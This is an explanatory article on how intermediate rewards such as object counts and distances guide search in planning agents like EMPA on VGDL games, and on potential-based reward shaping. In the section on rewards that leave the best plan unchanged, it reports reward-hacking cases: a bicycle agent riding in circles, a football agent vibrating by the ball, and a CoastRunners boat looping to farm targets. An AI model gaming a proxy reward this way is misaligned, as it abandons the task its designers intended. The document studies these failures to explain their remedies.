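# Intermediate rewards for planning agents: how object counts and distances guide search, and how they mislead it

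## How a planning agent searches, and why rare rewards defeat it

A planning agent is a program that chooses its actions by simulating where they would lead and comparing the results, so it needs a measure of how good each result is. Often the designer cares only whether the agent wins, but most simulations stop well before the agent has won or lost. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, which are scores that rise as the agent appears to get closer to winning.

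One example is a small video game on a ten-by-ten grid with five diamonds. The player's character, or avatar, walks around and picks up a diamond by stepping on it. The game gives one point when the avatar picks up the last diamond, and nothing before that.

A *state* is a full description of the game at one moment, giving the avatar's position and which diamonds remain. An *action* is one key press, either a step in one of four directions or the "use" key, which does nothing here. A *world model* is a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. A programmer can supply it, or the agent can learn it by playing. The *planner* is a procedure that runs the world model repeatedly to search for a sequence of actions worth carrying out. Simulating each state takes computing time, so the planner has a *node budget*, which is the number of states it may examine before it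 must return a plan.

The point for the last diamond is a *terminal reward* because it arrives only when the game ends. It is also a *sparse reward*, which *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines as one that is zero for almost all states and actions. This reward describes the goal correctly, but it gives a simulated walk that gathers four diamonds the same zero as a walk into the corner.

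An agent that counted the remaining diamonds could tell those two walks apart. The count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. Under the game's rules, the agent wins exactly when the count reaches zero. Before then, a lower count is a less certain sign of progress, because whether three diamonds left is better than four depends on where they are.

### Three ways to search

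Breadth-first search simulates all five actions from the current state, then all five from each resulting state, finishing each depth before starting the next. It uses no score, so a sparse reward cannot mislead it. If the simulator is exact and the game has no randomness, the first win it finds within its budget is a shortest one.

Best-first search keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet explored from. It repeatedly takes the highest-scoring state on the list, simulates every action from there, and adds the new states to the list. With a good score, the search goes almost straight to the goal. If every state scores the same, the tie-breaking rule determines the order of the search. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent,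 which searches this way. Its planner normally stops when it reaches a state that meets its goal. If the search budget runs out first, the published pseudocode returns the actions that lead to the highest-scoring state found so far, so the score determines the plan as well as the order of the search.

Monte Carlo tree search plays many simulated games from the current state and keeps averages. Each simulation walks down the tree of states it already knows, adds a new one, estimates that state's worth (often by playing on with random moves), and passes the result back up to every action along the way. On the walk down, the common version known as UCT picks the action with the largest value of

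$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result so far of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried that action there, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours actions it has tried less often. In the diamond game almost every simulation returns zero, so $Q$ is zero for every action. Only the square-root term is left, and it spreads the simulations evenly across the actions. *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) compares this to looking for a needle in a haystack.

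### The arithmetic

With five actions, there are $5^n$ sequences of $n$ steps. Collecting five scattered diamonds can easily take twenty steps, and there are about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ sequences of that length.

| Steps ahead | Sequences of exactly that length | Simulated states needed to cover everything up to there |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 625 | 780 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,905 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 12,207,030 |
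| 20 | about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ | about $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ |

EMPA's long-range search starts with a budget of 1,000 simulated states. With five actions available, that covers every sequence of up to four steps (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 states) and about 7% of the five-step sequences. EMPA doubles the budget after repeated failures, but covering every sequence of up to twenty steps would take 37 doublings. The programs that Tsividis and colleagues tested also had a sixth action, doing nothing, which human players did not need because their games kept running without input. With six actions, 1,000 states cover every sequence only up to three steps.

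These figures overstate the problem because they assume that every sequence leads somewhere new. A step left followed by a step right returns the avatar to where it began, and a planner that recognises the repeat can discard it. The toy diamond game is fairly easy because it has at most 3,200 states (100 positions times $2^5$ combinations of remaining diamonds), and a budget of 1,000 covers nearly a third of them.

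Search stops being easy once other things move. A monster that can stand on any square raises the total to 320,000, and two different monsters raise it to 32 million. EMPA keeps a simulated state only if it makes a simple fact true for the first time in the search, such as a particular object being on a particular square. Tsividis and colleagues found that this filter worked badly in games with many moving objects, because the objects kept producing new facts while the avatar stood still. They had to add a penalty for staying in the same place.

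Faster computers help only a little. With five actions to choose from, an exhaustive search given thirty times the computing budget can look about two more steps ahead. Monte Carlo tree search is not exhaustive, but it also gained little in an experiment by Mark Nelson. Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018) report in *General Video Game AI* that Nelson gave the method up to thirty times its usual budget on a large collection of small video games. It improved only marginally, by losing less often rather than winning more. That would make sense if dangers tend to be a few steps away and victory much further off, but Nelson concluded more broadly that the variety of the games was also part of the difficulty.

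### What an intermediate reward adds

Suppose the planner scores each state of the diamond game by the number of diamonds left, prefers lower scores, and breaks ties in favour of the oldest state. When a simulated step picks up a diamond, the new state outranks everything else on the list, and the search continues from there. This splits the problem into five short searches. If each diamond lies four steps from the last, the planner needs at most 5 × 780 = 3,900 simulated states, even without merging repeated states. A blind search to the same depth of 20 steps needs $1.2 \times 10^{14}$.

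The saving depends on the diamonds being close together. If the nearest one is ten steps away, the count doesn't change until the agent reaches it, and a blind search over those steps can examine 12 million states. Tsividis and colleagues call changes in object counts "too sparse to guide search on their own", and EMPA adds a finer score based on distance. The next section gives the formulas.

A planner can score the state at the end of a plan or add up rewards at every step, and the two methods can rank the same plans differently. Suppose three diamonds remain, and two ten-step plans each collect one, the first plan on its first step and the second on its last. If a state's score is minus the number of diamonds left, a planner that scores only the end state gives both plans −2. A planner that adds up the scores after all ten steps gives −20 to the plan that collects early and −29 to the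 plan that collects late. If the planner instead adds one point when a diamond is collected and does not discount later rewards, the plans tie again. This rewards the change in a state's score, which is the idea behind potential functions, discussed later as a way to guide a search without altering which plan is best.

EMPA's best-first search ranks individual states, while Monte Carlo tree search normally adds up rewards, usually giving later ones less weight. In tree search, a designer can also add an estimated value for the last state of each simulation. The same formula can therefore behave differently in the two kinds of planner.

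Guo and colleagues tested whether better rewards justify the computing time they take. They trained a neural network to supply a bonus reward inside the simulations of a Monte Carlo planner on 25 Atari games, but judged the planner only by its real game score. The bonus significantly improved play in 18 games. Because computing the bonus took extra time, they also gave the ordinary planner comparable time to search twice as deep or run twice as many simulations. In 15 of those 18 games, the planner with the bonus outscored both versions. In Q\*Bert, where the character can fall off a pyramid, the bonus raised the average score from 2,706 to 47,599, while the better ordinary planner with extra search scored 6,444. The game's own score does not change during the fall, but the learned bonus penalised the step over the edge. The experiment shows that changing the reward can improve play more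 than doubling the search. It is weak evidence about hand-written scores in a game with a single reward, because these bonuses were learned and the games gave points along the way.

### Training a policy and ranking futures

Much of the literature on intermediate rewards is about reinforcement learning rather than search. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to prefer, usually by learning a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each state. Murphy distinguishes *background planning*, which uses simulated experience to improve a policy, from *decision-time planning*, which uses a simulator to compare possible futures and choose the next action.

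An intermediate reward can be used to train a policy or to rank a planner's simulated futures, but a badly chosen reward affects the two differently. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Once the policy has learned that habit, deleting the bonus does not remove it; the agent needs more training. A planner that only ranks simulated futures learns no such habit, so a change to the score takes effect in its next plan. However, planning is slower because the planner has to search again for each decision, or at least each new plan. Some systems combine training and planning. AlphaZero, the board-game program, trains a network on the results of its own tree search and then uses the network to guide later searches.

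EMPA learns the rules of a game from experience but does not train a policy. It uses intermediate rewards only to rank simulated futures, which makes their effect on search fairly easy to isolate.

### Why researchers use VGDL games

EMPA plays games written in VGDL, the Video Game Description Language, which Tom Schaul introduced in 2013. A VGDL game description specifies the objects, how they move, what happens when two kinds of object collide, and the conditions for winning and losing. Separate level files define the board layouts. The diamond game needs little more than a rule that a diamond disappears when the avatar touches it and a rule that the player wins when no diamonds are left.

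Short descriptions make controlled experiments easy, because a researcher can change one rule and leave the rest alone. *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (2026) gives this as its reason for using the language. Tsividis and colleagues started with 27 games, 17 of them from the General Video Game AI competition, and wrote one to four variants of each, bringing the total to 90. Their Boulderdash requires the player to collect nine diamonds before leaving the level, and a variant requires three. In the original Lemmings, the player must dig a tunnel to win but loses points for digging, so the running score can discourage the actions needed to win. In a variant, digging earns points.

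VGDL games can also be used to compare agents with people. Tsividis and colleagues recruited 300 players, twenty for each game, and showed every object as a plain coloured block so that nobody could recognise a key or a door by its picture. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 32 adults who learned VGDL games inside a brain scanner. People solved 75% of their levels and EMPA solved 64%. The study also tested eight Qwen and DeepSeek reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before acting. The best of them solved 65%, and a standard deep-learning agent with no world model solved 28%. Games that required several subgoals in sequence, or cooperation with other characters, were harder for every agent.

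VGDL is a limited test bed. *How difficult is the GVG-AI competition?* points out that the collection contains nothing like chess, StarCraft or even Tetris. EMPA also considers only winning and losing conditions in which the number of some kind of object reaches zero. A score built from object counts suits such games unusually well, so success there may not carry over to tasks whose goals can't be expressed as counts.

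Even in these games, a lower count does not always mean that the agent is closer to winning. Suppose that picking up the nearest diamond shuts a gate in front of the other four. The count falls from five to four, so a planner that ranks states by the count ranks this state above the previous one, even though the game can no longer be won. The same count cut the search from $10^{14}$ states to a few thousand, so we need to know when a score that helps a search also changes what the search finds.

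## Rewards built from object counts and distances

EMPA's best-first search scores each simulated state with a short formula, so we can work out by hand which states the planner prefers. Tsividis and colleagues define the score as the sum of three rewards:

$$V = R_{\text{goal}} + R_{\text{subgoal}} + R_{\text{gradient}}$$

The planner computes all three rewards from the state and the agent's current best guess at the game rules. The goal reward is infinite for a win, minus infinite for a loss and zero otherwise, so it is as sparse as the game's own reward. The planner never searches past a loss.

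The other two rewards distinguish between the remaining states. The subgoal reward is an *object-count reward*, which depends on how many objects of some class remain compared with the number the goal requires. A *subgoal* is any state in which the count has moved toward the number required, such as when one fewer diamond is on the board. The *goal gradient* depends on the distance between objects whose contact would advance a goal, such as the avatar and the nearest diamond.

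### How the rules of a game produce its score

EMPA's planner uses the rules the agent has learned to determine what to count and which distances to measure. In the diamond game, the winning condition gives the class to count (diamonds) and the target number (zero). The planner then searches the collision rules for any by which a diamond is destroyed, picked up or turned into something else, since each would lower the count. The rule it finds involves the avatar, so the planner rewards states in which the avatar is near a diamond.

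The same procedure produces different rewards in other games. In Sokoban, the player wins by pushing boxes into holes, so the planner rewards states in which a box is near a hole. In Missile Command, the player loses when spaceships have destroyed all of the player's bases, so the planner rewards states in which a spaceship is far from a base.

Tsividis and colleagues argue that the score generalises because they wrote it in terms of goals, classes of object and contacts between them, which all the games share. They can therefore apply one formula to every game. A reward written for a single game, such as "minus the distance to the key", would need rewriting for the next. In the original version of Aliens, a copy of Space Invaders, the player has to shoot all the aliens. In one variant, the player wins by destroying the protective base instead. Once EMPA has learned the new winning condition,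 its planner starts counting pieces of the base without a programmer having to change the formula.

EMPA also uses its planner to explore. Before it has learned what a diamond does, it sets a goal of touching one, and a goal gradient can guide the avatar there. When it learns that the number of objects in a class can fall, it sets a goal of removing them all, because that is the only way to find out whether doing so wins the game. The score therefore includes possible winning conditions that EMPA has not confirmed, some of which are false.

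One weakness of the procedure is that it looks back only one rule. In the game Relational, the player wins by getting rid of blue potions, which fire destroys. The second level starts without any fire, and the avatar has to touch a red potion to turn it into fire. The planner can work out that fire should be near the blue potions, but there is no fire to measure from, and the procedure doesn't look for rules that create it. In the fourth level, the player has to turn a green potion into a box, push the box into a purple potion to make fire, and then push the blue potion into the fire. The early steps change neither the number of blue potions nor their distance from a fire, so EMPA has to find those steps by undirected search or through its curiosity about untried contacts.

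Sokoban has a smaller gap of the same kind. To push a box towards a hole, the avatar often has to walk round to the far side of the box first, and the distance between the box and the hole doesn't change while it walks.

### The two formulas

The subgoal reward is

$$R_{\text{subgoal}} = \rho \sum_{g} \sigma_g\,\frac{n_g - N_g}{n_g^2}$$

The sum runs over the winning and losing conditions that the agent knows or suspects. For each condition $g$, $n_g$ is the current count of the relevant class and $N_g$ is the count at which the condition is met. The sign $\sigma_g$ is +1 for a winning condition and −1 for a losing one. The weight $\rho$ sets the importance of counts relative to distances, and EMPA sets it to 100.

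In the diamond game $N_g$ is zero. With $n$ diamonds left, the reward is

$$100 \times \frac{n-0}{n^2} = \frac{100}{n}$$

The goal gradient has a similar form:

$$R_{\text{gradient}} = -\sum_{g} \sigma_g\,\frac{d_g}{n_g^2}$$

Here $d_g$ is the shortest distance between an object of the class that condition $g$ counts and an object that can remove it. For the diamonds, the distance term is minus the distance to the nearest diamond, divided by $n^2$, so a smaller distance gives a higher score.

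| Diamonds left | Subgoal reward | Gain from the latest pickup | Gain from one step closer to the nearest diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | – | 0.04 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 8.3 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 50 | 16.7 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 1 |

Both formulas divide by zero when no diamonds are left. This causes no trouble in the search, which ends when it reaches a known or suspected win.

The signs flip for losing conditions. In Missile Command, the subgoal reward is −33.3 with three bases left, −50 with two and −100 with one. The goal gradient becomes positive, so with two bases left and the nearest spaceship six squares from one of them, this condition contributes −50 + 6/4 = −48.5. Many games also end in a loss when the avatar dies. Because there is only one avatar, the subgoal reward for this condition stays at −100 while the avatar is alive and doesn't affect any comparison. The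 gradient still rewards keeping away from whatever can kill the avatar.

The formula doesn't quite match its description. Tsividis and colleagues write that states are "penalized proportional to their distance from object-count goals". A proportional penalty would be −100 times the number of diamonds left, so every pickup would be worth 100 points. The published formula gives a reciprocal, so the first of five diamonds is worth 5 points and the fourth is worth 50.

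With a single winning condition, the reciprocal formula and a proportional penalty rank the counts in the same order, but they differ when the agent has several conditions to pursue. In the game Explore/Exploit, the player wins by picking up every gem of any one colour. Suppose ten red gems and two blue ones remain. Under the reciprocal formula, taking a blue gem adds 50 points and taking a red one adds about 1.1, so the planner strongly favours finishing the blue set. A proportional penalty would treat the two pickups as equally good. Dividing the distance by the square of the count also favours the blue set, since a step towards the nearest of two blue gems is worth 25 times as much as a step towards the nearest of ten red ones.

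### Why counts carry a weight of 100

Picking up a diamond can make the distance part of the score worse, because the nearest diamond was one square away and the next one may be on the other side of the board. The gain from the lower count has to outweigh that loss, or the planner will score standing next to a diamond higher than picking it up.

Suppose two diamonds are left and the avatar is beside one of them. The subgoal reward is 50 and the goal gradient is −1/4, so the state scores 49.75. If the avatar takes the diamond, the score becomes 100 minus the distance to the last one, which is higher unless the last diamond is more than 50.25 squares away. No two squares on a ten-by-ten board are more than 18 steps apart, so taking the diamond always raises the score there.

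With a weight of 10, the same state would score 5 − 0.25 = 4.75, and taking the diamond would change the score to 10 minus the distance to the last one. The pickup would lower the score whenever the last diamond was more than 5.25 squares away. At nine squares, the score after the pickup would be 1. A state with both diamonds untouched scores 5 minus a quarter of the distance to the nearer one, which is above 1 at any distance under 16 squares. With the diamonds nine squares apart on a ten-by-ten board, every square is less than 16 squares from one of them. On these two terms alone, the search would explore every position it could reach without taking a diamond before it continued from the state after the pickup. If the budget ran out first, the planner would return a plan that ended next to a diamond without taking it.

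The exact value of the weight matters much less than its rough size. A pickup comes closest to lowering the score when two diamonds are left. With five left, the next diamond would have to be more than 80 squares away for a pickup to lower the score. On a ten-by-ten board, any weight above 35.5 would make every pickup an improvement. A larger board needs a larger weight, because distances grow with the board while the value of a diamond does not. Tsividis and colleagues report no experiments with other weights, so these conclusions rest on arithmetic alone.

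These equations date from 2021, and a later article on EMPA, "Human-level learning of complex novel tasks as theory-based modelling, exploration and planning", may have revised them. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026), which describes a system that writes its own simulators of unfamiliar games, cites the article under that title. A list of publications at MIT dates the article to 14 May 2026, and it has three authors in addition to the original eight. It is probably the 2021 study renamed, because a CV from the Gershman Lab, which one of EMPA's authors runs, lists the work under its 2021 title as in press at the same journal.

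### The search loop and its three modes

The planner adds two tests to basic best-first search. Each time it simulates a new state, it uses a novelty test to determine whether to add that state to the list of states to explore from, and a stopping test to determine whether to return the actions that led to that state.

States that the planner simulates count toward the budget even if it then discards them. Discarding a state therefore saves only the work of simulating the states that would have followed from it.

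The planner also simulates only one outcome for each action. In a game where butterflies move at random, a plan depends on a single guess about where they will go. EMPA compensates by comparing the game with the simulated state after each real move. It plans again if the avatar is not where it was predicted to be, or if a dangerous object is away from its predicted position and within three squares.

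The stopping test and the budget depend on which of three modes the planner is in.

| Mode | What ends the search successfully | Node budget |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | A known or suspected win, or a contact that the agent wants to try | 1,000, doubling after repeated failures |
| Short-term | Any of the above, or any subgoal | 200, 500 or 1,000, chosen at random each time |
| Stall | A short plan that does not lose | 50 |

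Six actions give 216 possible three-step sequences. A short-term search with a budget of 200 cannot try them all, so it relies on the goal gradient to reach a diamond ten steps away.

EMPA begins each new game in short-term mode. If the search fails, a controller checks whether the agent is stuck. The agent counts as stuck if it has lost twice in the same way, or if nothing moves except the avatar, since waiting will not open up new possibilities. A stuck agent switches to long-term mode. Otherwise it stalls for one round of planning and tries again. If long-term planning fails more than once from the same state, EMPA restarts the level with twice the budget. Tsividis and colleagues set no time limit on individual searches but stopped each game after 24 hours.

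In short-term mode, reaching the subgoal ends the search as well as earning points. The planner returns the first simulated plan that picks up a diamond, whatever its score. This would limit the damage from a badly chosen weight, but it also commits the agent to that diamond without checking whether it can still win afterwards, which matters in games with dead ends.

### Discarding states that contain nothing new

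The novelty test, which discards any state that makes no simple fact true for the first time, comes from a method called Iterative Width. Some facts record whether a particular object is present or gone, and others record where it is. The planner also records which way the avatar is facing. It keeps a table of all the facts that have been true so far in the search.

This greatly shrinks the search. If we ignore the direction the avatar faces, the diamond game has 100 facts about the avatar's position and five about missing diamonds. Each state the planner keeps must contain at least one fact that no earlier state contained, so it can keep only about 105 of the game's 3,200 states.

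The filter can also discard states that the planner needs. For example, an avatar might start on the middle square of a corridor nine squares long, with a diamond at each end. The search first simulates a step in each direction, which adds "the avatar is on square 6, facing right" to the table. It might then go left, pick up the diamond on square 1 and turn back. By the time the avatar steps right onto square 6, if not before, every fact in the state is already in the table, including the absence of the left-hand diamond, so the planner discards the state. The same thing happens if it collects the right-hand diamond first. Under the published rule, a single search cannot find the route to both diamonds, even with a larger budget.

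Short-term mode avoids the problem by returning a plan after one diamond. The agent carries out that plan, and the next search starts from the new position with an empty table. Here, the subgoals both supply points and split the task into pieces that the filter can handle.

Moving objects cause the opposite problem, too many new facts. To limit them, EMPA ignores the positions of objects it classifies as moving at random, objects it predicts will last less than five seconds, and shots the agent has fired. It also adds the penalty for repeated positions, which the formula for $V$ leaves out. To calculate the penalty, EMPA counts how many times the avatar has been in the same place facing the same way, squares that count, and multiplies the result by 10 if other things in the game move. Walking back along a corridor doesn't count as a repeat, because the avatar faces the other way.

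The penalty is large compared with the rewards for progress. If the count includes the current visit, the penalty in a game with moving objects rises from 10 points on the first visit to 40 on the second. That increase of 30 is more than the agent earns for any of the first three of five diamonds. With 20 targets left, removing the next one is worth only about 0.26 points. A plan that waits for a target to come within reach can therefore score worse than one that keeps moving and achieves nothing. In short-term mode the planner would still accept the waiting plan if it found it, but the low score would make the search take longer to find it.

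### Special rules for resources and projectiles

Counts and distances give poor guidance when the player needs a tool. In Zelda, the player has to pick up a key and then reach a door. If the winning condition refers only to the door, picking up the key changes no relevant count, and the goal gradient pulls the avatar towards a door it cannot yet use. EMPA handles this with a separate rule that makes picking up a resource a subgoal. The rule applies when the agent gets its first unit of a resource and when it is carrying as much as it can, because the conditional rules in these games depend on those two amounts. Tsividis and colleagues give no separate weight for this subgoal.

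A sword appears in front of the avatar only for a moment, so most of the time there is no sword to measure a distance from. EMPA measures from the avatar instead, which encourages the avatar to approach whatever the sword can destroy.

A missile may take ten steps to cross the board and hit its target, and no object count changes until it hits. In the meantime the avatar could make any of about 60 million sequences of moves (six actions over ten steps), nearly all irrelevant to the shot. So when the agent fires, the planner simulates random actions until the missile has left the screen, or for as many steps as there are squares along the board's longer side. If the missile achieves a subgoal in that time, the planner credits it to firing. While a shot is in the air and the avatar is at least three squares from any known danger, the only action the search considers is doing nothing.

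Tsividis and colleagues describe these rules as "not strictly necessary" but helpful when the planning budget is limited. But the agent did not learn the rule about resources, which is a judgement about what tends to be useful in games.

A later planner, described in *Language and Experience* (2025), relies much more heavily on such judgements. The paper cites EMPA as a model for balancing curiosity with winning, but its planner scores possible collisions between objects instead of whole states. A collision gets 10 points if it contributes to winning, 8 if it protects an essential resource, 6 if it creates a useful tool, 2 if it collects a resource or reward, and 0 otherwise. The planner adds a curiosity bonus equal to the share of its candidate theories that disagree with the most common prediction about the collision. If 12 of 20 theories predict that an object will vanish and the other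 8 predict that it will move, the bonus is 8/20 = 0.4.

The bonus is always less than 1, and the smallest reward for a useful collision is 2, so an agent that believes coins are worth collecting will prefer collecting one more coin to running the most informative experiment available. EMPA's long-term mode, by contrast, accepts a plan to try an unknown contact as readily as a plan to win. The newer score can reward making a tool, which EMPA's counts would not reward in a game like Relational. However, it gives no credit for getting closer, so the agent has to find a way to cause the collision by random search over ten-step action sequences.

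### How much EMPA knows in advance

EMPA starts every game with a good deal of knowledge about what games are like.

| Subject | What the designers built in | What the agent has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A list of the objects and their positions, in place of an image | How each class moves |
| Avatar | Which object it is, what type it is and what it fires | What happens when it touches things |
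| Walls | Which objects are walls, and that they stay still | That walls block movement |
| Collisions | Fourteen possible effects, which are the same every time under the same conditions | Which effect follows from which collision |
| Goals | The player wins or loses when some count reaches zero | Which class to count |
| Resources | Picking them up is progress | What they make possible |
| Projectiles | The planner should follow a shot to its end | What the shot destroys |

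One objection is that the knowledge in this list explains most of EMPA's success. The deep-learning agents it was compared with learned from images and had none of this knowledge. EMPA's designers also wrote many of the test games themselves and did not run it on established benchmarks such as Atari. On this view, EMPA is a collection of shortcuts that suit one family of games, and calling it "human-level reinforcement learning" overstates what it does. The shortcuts would not carry over to richer games, where the number of possible rules grows too fast for this kind of search.

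Parts of the objection are too strong. Most of the base games came from an existing competition, although the designers altered some of the levels. The designers also describe several of the built-in facts as conveniences, arguing that with more computation EMPA could work out which object is the avatar and which are the walls. A more general reply is that designers could replace the built-in parts one at a time, for example by using a neural network to pick out objects from an image or to suggest likely rules. That is a proposal for further research, and EMPA's results don't show that it would succeed.

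Tsividis and colleagues defend EMPA's strong built-in knowledge mainly as a claim about how people learn. People bring prior knowledge to a new video game. Even infants expect the world to contain solid objects and agents with goals, and EMPA is meant to model how a person with that background learns a game in a few minutes. Tsividis and colleagues never intended the deep-learning agents as a serious account of human learning. In practice, the agent also needs some restriction on the games it considers, because even with only ten classes of object, EMPA's rule language can describe more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ different games, and the agent has to choose among them after a few hundred moves. They accept that systems with less built-in knowledge might do as well, and that nobody knows whether the approach would work where the world fits the agent's assumptions less closely.

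This defence is more convincing for some rows of the table than for others. Research on infants supports starting with objects, agents and causes, but not a reciprocal formula, a weight of 100 or a rule that resources are always worth having. Those are engineering choices, which we have to judge by how well the planner plays. Tsividis and colleagues tested the larger choices by removing subgoals and goal gradients from the planner, but they do not describe using a separate set of games to choose the numbers.

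The assumption about goals matters most for the score because both formulas depend on it, and it fails in some of the games EMPA played. In Survive Zombies, the player wins by staying alive for 500 steps. No count reaches zero then, so EMPA cannot represent the real winning condition. Its score can include only the losing conditions and any false winning conditions it has not ruled out. EMPA can still play sensibly, because the score for the losing condition rises with distance from the nearest zombie, and the game mostly requires keeping away from zombies.

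## When an intermediate reward leaves the best plan unchanged

The best-known failures of intermediate rewards come from reinforcement learning, where an agent's rewards add up. If the agent can collect the same bonus repeatedly, it may earn more that way than by finishing the task.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it" (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward while heading towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back. Later accounts differ in the details. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, attributes the circling to a bonus for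 balancing, while Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, say the agent rode in small circles and earned reward for moving near the goal.

The football agent mentioned earlier failed in a similar way. In Forbes and colleagues' version, a robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a third case, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The player scores by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

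DeepMind (2020) describes the target points as an intermediate reward, but they were the game's own score, not a reward OpenAI had added. To fix the agent, OpenAI would have had to stop rewarding repeated hits and also add a reward for finishing, because the game gave no direct reward for progress round the course.

### Rewarding changes in a potential

The bicycle's designers could have subtracted reward whenever the agent rode away from the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer chooses a *potential function* $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives its usual reward plus

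$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for every step it waits. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with the added reward if and only if it is optimal without it. The potential can be any bounded function of the state, even a very bad guess about which states are good.

Three states, A, B and C, form a ring, with an exit from C to the goal. If the designer gives 3 points for each step towards the exit and nothing for the step from C back to A, the agent can earn 6 points a lap. The designer could instead give the states potentials of 0, 3 and 6.

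| Step | Bonus for progress only | Potential-based, no discount | Potential-based, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| B to C | 3 | 3 | 2.4 |
| C to A | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Whole lap from A | 6 | 0 | 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.81 × 6 = 0 |

The step from C back to A now takes away everything the agent gained on the other two steps. With discounting, a lap that starts at B adds up to −0.81. Endless laps from B add up to −3, but so does every other endless path from B, so the agent can't avoid the loss by doing something other than circling.

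The proof shows why. Over $H$ steps, the added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^H\Phi(s_H)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second subtracts it. The second adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ and the third subtracts it, and so on. After $H$ steps, only $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$ remains. If the task never ends and $\gamma$ is below 1, $\gamma^H$ shrinks to zero, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. This amount depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. This also holds when outcomes are random, because the terms cancel in every possible sequence of states and therefore in the average.

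Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other change can make a suboptimal policy look best in some task, so a designer who uses one has to know something about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this result by describing the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, in 1975 Porteus established a result similar to the 1999 paper's.

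### Tasks that end

When a game ends, the term $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)$ doesn't shrink to zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the agent can step into either of two final states, one worth 100 points with a potential of 10 and the other worth nothing with a potential of 1,000. If the starting potential is zero, the agent compares $100 + 10\gamma$ with $1{,}000\gamma$ and chooses the worthless state whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1.

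The same thing can happen in the diamond game with a much more sensible potential. Suppose the potential is minus the number of diamonds left, a win is worth 1 point and there is no discounting. A policy that always collects four diamonds and then dies raises the potential from −5 to −1 and earns 4 points. A policy that wins half the time and otherwise dies before collecting anything earns either 6 points or nothing, an average of 3. The agent therefore prefers the first policy, even though it never wins.

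Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state ends the episode. The bonuses then total 5 however the game ends, though dying with five diamonds left earns a seemingly absurd bonus of 5. The policy that sometimes wins now correctly scores half a point higher. The rule also covers episodes cut off after a fixed number of steps. A state that ends one episode can keep its ordinary potential in another where play continues.

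### How much a potential helps a learner

The theorem doesn't cover how quickly an agent finds the optimal policy. Many reinforcement learners store an estimate of future reward for each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) made the effect on learning precise by comparing two such learners. One receives potential-based rewards. The other receives only the ordinary reward but starts with every estimate in state $s$ higher by $\Phi(s)$.

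If both learners have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amount at every step. Each update compares the discounted estimate for the next state with the estimate for the current one. The head start therefore adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the update, which equals the bonus the other learner receives. If the two learners choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, as almost all learners do, they also behave identically.

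A potential is therefore a first guess that experience gradually corrects, which can take a long time if the guess is bad. Wiewiora notes that when initial estimates are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach a goal even once. If the estimates start high enough and the task has no randomness, the agent needs only polynomial time.

The best potential is the true value of each state, the total reward an optimal agent would collect from there. With that potential, every optimal action earns a combined reward of zero and every other action earns less. Nobody has the true values in advance, so designers approximate them. Ng and colleagues used a potential close to an object count for a grid where the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. In the version Klassen gives, each flag raised the potential by a fifth of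 the estimated length of the task. Agents with this potential learned the route faster.

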